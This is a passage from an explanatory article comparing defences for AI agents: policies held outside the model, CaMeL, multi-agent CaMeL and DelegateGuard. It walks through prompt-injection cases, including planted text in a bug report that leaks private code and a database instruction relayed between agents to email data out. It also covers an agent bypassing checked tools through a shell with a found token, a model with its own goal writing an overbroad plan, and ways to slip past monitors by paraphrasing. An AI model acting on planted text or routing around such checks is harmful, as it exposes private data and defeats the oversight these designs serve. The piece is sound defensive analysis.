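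### Why the policy must come from outside the model

Mellafe Zuvic rejects letting the model write the rules for a task from the engineer's request. Planted text that changes the account in a tool call can't also change a list that the model has no way to edit. If the model wrote the list, the same text could corrupt both the call and the list, and the check would compare one compromised output with another.

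He applies this to every stage, including rules that a model drafts in advance or updates during a session. The strict version is easier to rely on because people often approve things without close review, though it seems stricter than necessary for a draft that a person reviews carefully before any untrusted text arrives.

The drawback is that somebody has to turn requests into rules without the language model, the tool best suited to interpreting them. "Label the new bug reports" is easy enough to translate into permitted operations, but many requests at work are vaguer.

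A proposal by Nik Kale, an engineer who works on agent identity standards, has this difficulty. In SC Media's *After the identity fix*, he suggests that the software around the model create a signed record of each request and the operation it calls for. Each tool would then refuse any action that doesn't match the record. If the user asked only for a summary of a PDF, a call to change a customer's email address would fail. But ordinary software would have to decide which operations a request calls for, and Kale doesn't explain how. In the report 112 case, if the engineer's record included posting comments, the leak would match it. Kale reports no test of the idea.

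### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) lets a model write the plan but keeps untrusted text away from that model. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. One model receives the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. A second model reads emails, web pages and other untrusted material, but it has no tools and can only return values such as a name or an address. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.

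In one example, a model writes a program that reads messages in a channel, has a second model find Bob's email address in them, and sends him "Meeting at 3pm". An instruction planted in the channel can't add a step to the program, because the model that wrote the program never sees the messages. However, the instruction could still make the second model return the attacker's address.

CaMeL tags each value with its source and who may read it, and carries the tags along when the program combines values. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy that can refuse the call based on these tags. CaMeL calls the tags capabilities. Like Hardy's capabilities, they attach permission to the thing itself, but they are labels on data rather than references to files.

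In the repository example, the first model would write a program that goes through the new reports, uses the second model to choose a label for each and check whether it is a duplicate, and then labels or closes it. The program has no step that reads private code or posts a comment, so report 112 can't trigger either action. If the engineer also asked for replies based on private fixes, the program would contain both steps. A policy could then use the tags to block public posting of any text derived from code that only employees may read.

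The stranger could still influence the outcome by writing that report 98 is a duplicate of his own. If the second model accepted the claim, the program would close report 98. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) notes that untrusted data can determine which branch of a plan runs, though it can't create new branches.

The protection against overreach is partial. The agent can't discover a fix halfway through and decide to share it, because the plan is already written. But the first model could write a plan that does too much from the start, for example by closing all old reports. A model with its own goal could do this deliberately, and a contractor's request would count as the trusted instruction. In these cases, only the policies can block the action.

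*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that on AgentDojo, a standard set of tests for prompt injection, CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks and completes about as many tasks as an unprotected agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the drop in completed tasks as comparatively modest and expect it to shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. But benchmark tasks tend to have clear instructions. An employee who tells an agent to "deal with whatever is in my inbox" is asking it to choose its next steps based on untrusted text, which CaMeL prevents.

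### When one CaMeL agent instructs another

CaMeL's protection can fail when several agents work together, even if each agent has it. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system with a main agent, a database agent and a notification agent, all running on GPT-5.2. They asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack, and planted an instruction in the database to send the data to an outside email address.

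The database agent and the main agent kept to their plans. But the main agent put the summary, including the planted instruction, into its request to the notification agent. The notification agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, included the extra email in its plan, and sent it. An emailed invoice became a payment instruction in the same way, because information about where the text came from was lost.

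Multi-CaMeL addresses the gap between agents by giving them one channel for trusted instructions and another for data that the planning model can't see. On a benchmark its developers built for multi-agent systems, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The gap therefore let few attacks through on this benchmark, but an attacker who knew about it would presumably succeed more than 0.2% of the time. Multi-CaMeL completed fewer tasks, though the loss was modest with the strongest models.

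They ran all of this without data policies, to test only the separation of plan and data. A policy against sending applicants' details outside the company might have stopped the email.

### DelegateGuard: grants limited by purpose

Surapani and colleagues argue that a decision about a tool call should draw on both a record of who passed authority to whom and a record of where the content came from. CaMeL is strongest at tracking where content came from. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on who passed authority to whom, although its design also labels data.

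When a user starts a task, a trusted component called the adapter issues a grant, which the paper writes as

$$G = \langle h, p, L, O, S, d, r \rangle.$$

Here $h$ is the agent that holds the grant and $p$ is the purpose, such as summarising a contract. $L$ contains the kinds of data the agent may handle, $O$ the operations it may perform and $S$ the destinations it may send data to. $d$ limits how many times agents can pass the grant on, and $r$ records whether someone has cancelled it. A monitor outside the model checks each action against every part of the grant.

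An agent can give a sub-agent a narrower grant but never a wider one, much as Gallo requires each step to keep or reduce the authority it received. Cancelling a grant also cancels every grant derived from it, so a sub-agent still waiting in a queue can't continue after the user cancels the job.

For the repository task, the grant could cover reading, labelling and closing public reports, but not private code. If the engineer wanted the agent to consult private code, the company would need two grants. The monitor checks data and destinations separately, so a single grant covering both private code and public comments would allow the agent to put private code in public comments.

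Tran-Truong and colleagues tested five office workflows in which attackers planted instructions. One small open model tried to do what the attacker wanted in 42 of 45 cases, and another tried in 44. The monitor was certain to block every attempt, and did, because each one named something outside the grant. A more informative test used longer conversations in which the agent could try again after a refusal. Data leaked in 38 of 45 attacked runs without the monitor and in nine with it. The agents completed all 45 legitimate tasks with the monitor in place.

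All nine leaks were in code review, where the agent handles details of an unpublished vulnerability and posts comments that outsiders can read. All nine attacks on that workflow succeeded. It is also the workflow that most resembles the repository example.

### Why a monitor that ignores content can't stop this leak

Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that improving the same check wouldn't have helped. Suppose a monitor judges each action by the agent, the purpose, the data labels, the operation, the destination and the chain of grants, but ignores the message's content and length. Let $f(a)$ be the facts the monitor uses to judge an action $a$.

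Take a destination that the grant permits and that outsiders can read, such as comments on a public repository. Let $a$ be a harmless comment that the monitor allows, and let $b$ be a comment that contains a secret but is otherwise the same, so that $f(a) = f(b)$. The monitor sees only $f$, so

$$M(b) = M(f(b)) = M(f(a)) = \text{allow}.$$

An outsider then reads the secret. The monitor could avoid this only by refusing the harmless comment as well.

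The important assumption is that both comments have the same label. That is reasonable in the code-review workflow, where the agent may use the sensitive material in its comments but is limited in how much it may reveal. In the tests, a compromised agent could also declare that a message contained no labelled data, although labels are meant to come from the systems that store the data.

If the engineer's agent has no legitimate reason to post anything derived from private code, reliable labels can stop the leak. Text derived from private code would have a different label from an ordinary comment, so $f(a) \neq f(b)$ and the monitor could refuse it without reading it. CaMeL's interpreter is designed to keep such labels attached. But if the engineer wants the agent to tell users publicly that a fix is coming, based on private code, then the harmless comment and the leak both derive from private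 code, and something has to read the text to tell them apart.

Tran-Truong and colleagues therefore recommend adding a monitor that inspects content. Used by itself, their monitor stopped every leak but also blocked four of the five legitimate tasks, all except code review, because those four involved sending sensitive data to the user or to an internal system. Based on these results, inspecting only content sent to public destinations would have stopped the leaks without blocking any of the five tasks. This may not hold in practice, because the monitor searched for a known marker inside the secret. Real code has no such marker, and an agent can paraphrase the code.

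### Why Hardy's remedy carries over only in part

Hardy's solution gives the compiler a separate capability for each of its two files. This works because the compiler's code fixes which file serves which purpose, so nothing a customer types can swap them.

Suppose the engineer gives her agent two legitimate capabilities, one to read the private repository and one to comment on public reports. No code reserves the first for checking fixes and the second for acknowledgements. Tymshare's programmers had made this kind of choice in advance, but here the model makes it after reading her request and a stranger's report in the same sequence of text, so the stranger can influence it.

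Capabilities still help here because the stranger can't make the agent use one it doesn't have. An agent without a capability for the payroll system can't leak salaries from it, whatever the stranger writes. Capabilities limit which resources the agent can reach, but they don't determine which of those resources serve the task.

Before the agent reads any untrusted text, CaMeL generates a program that fixes how the agent will use each value. This makes the agent more like Tymshare's compiler, which also followed a fixed program. But Tymshare's programmers wrote their program once and could test it for months, whereas CaMeL's model writes a new one for every request, and no one has to review it.

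### What the designs cost

The main burden is writing the rules and dealing with legitimate tasks that they block. DelegateGuard takes one or two microseconds to make a decision, which is negligible next to the time a model takes to write a tool call.

Tran-Truong and colleagues tested how much depends on the rules by changing the adapter's settings in ten ways. Two changes, which each added one outside destination for convenience, let 30 of the 45 attacks through. Three changes, such as leaving out a necessary operation, blocked all 45 legitimate tasks. The other five made no difference. A company would notice within the hour if a rule stopped everyone's work, but it might not notice an extra destination until someone used it.

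Setting limits for each task also brings back, on a smaller scale, the problem of predicting what each employee will need. A company could write templates for common jobs such as sorting bug reports. For unusual jobs, employees would have to set the limits themselves or ask someone else to, and they might well choose the widest template to avoid interruptions.

CaMeL needs policies for each tool and a reliable source of tags. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes it as a promising prototype that needs more work before companies can depend on it, partly because information can leak through how long a program takes to run. Nikolaou and colleagues add that CaMeL detects a forbidden step only when the program reaches it. For example, if a company requires approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network, an agent whose plan omits that approval could run a long analysis and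 then fail at the end. Their extension, CaMeLoT, checks the whole plan before it runs and can have the model repair the plan, but it may reject some safe plans.

All of these checks work only on calls that pass through them. Tran-Truong and colleagues say a company must also block other routes to the network. This is a serious problem for coding agents, which often have a tool that runs any command on the employee's computer. An agent that finds a token in a file can use that tool to contact the server directly, as the PocketOS agent presumably did. A rule about the official GitHub tool would not apply to such a call. The company would have to keep the credentials out of the agent's reach and let only the checking program use them.

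### The designs compared

The table covers one harm, posting private code on report 112. It assumes every call passes through the check and the labels on data are correct. CaMeL appears twice because Peters-Gill and colleagues ran it without data policies, and a company might do the same. "Partly" for planted text means the attack fails unless the engineer's own request already calls for both reading private code and posting comments.

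ScopeGate and DelegateGuard would fail more often against a different harm, such as closing every old report. The agent needs permission to close reports, and neither design can identify which ones the engineer wanted closed.

| Design | Outside text | Requester with less access | Overreach | Honest mistake | Model's own goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requester and agent must both hold the right | no | yes | no | no | no |
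| Token valid for one service | no | no | no | no | no |
| ScopeGate, private reads forbidden | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| ScopeGate, private reads permitted | no | no | no | no | no |
| CaMeL without data policies | partly | no | partly | no | no |
| CaMeL with a policy against posting private code | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| DelegateGuard, private code barred from comments | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
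| DelegateGuard, private code permitted in comments | no | no | no | no | no |
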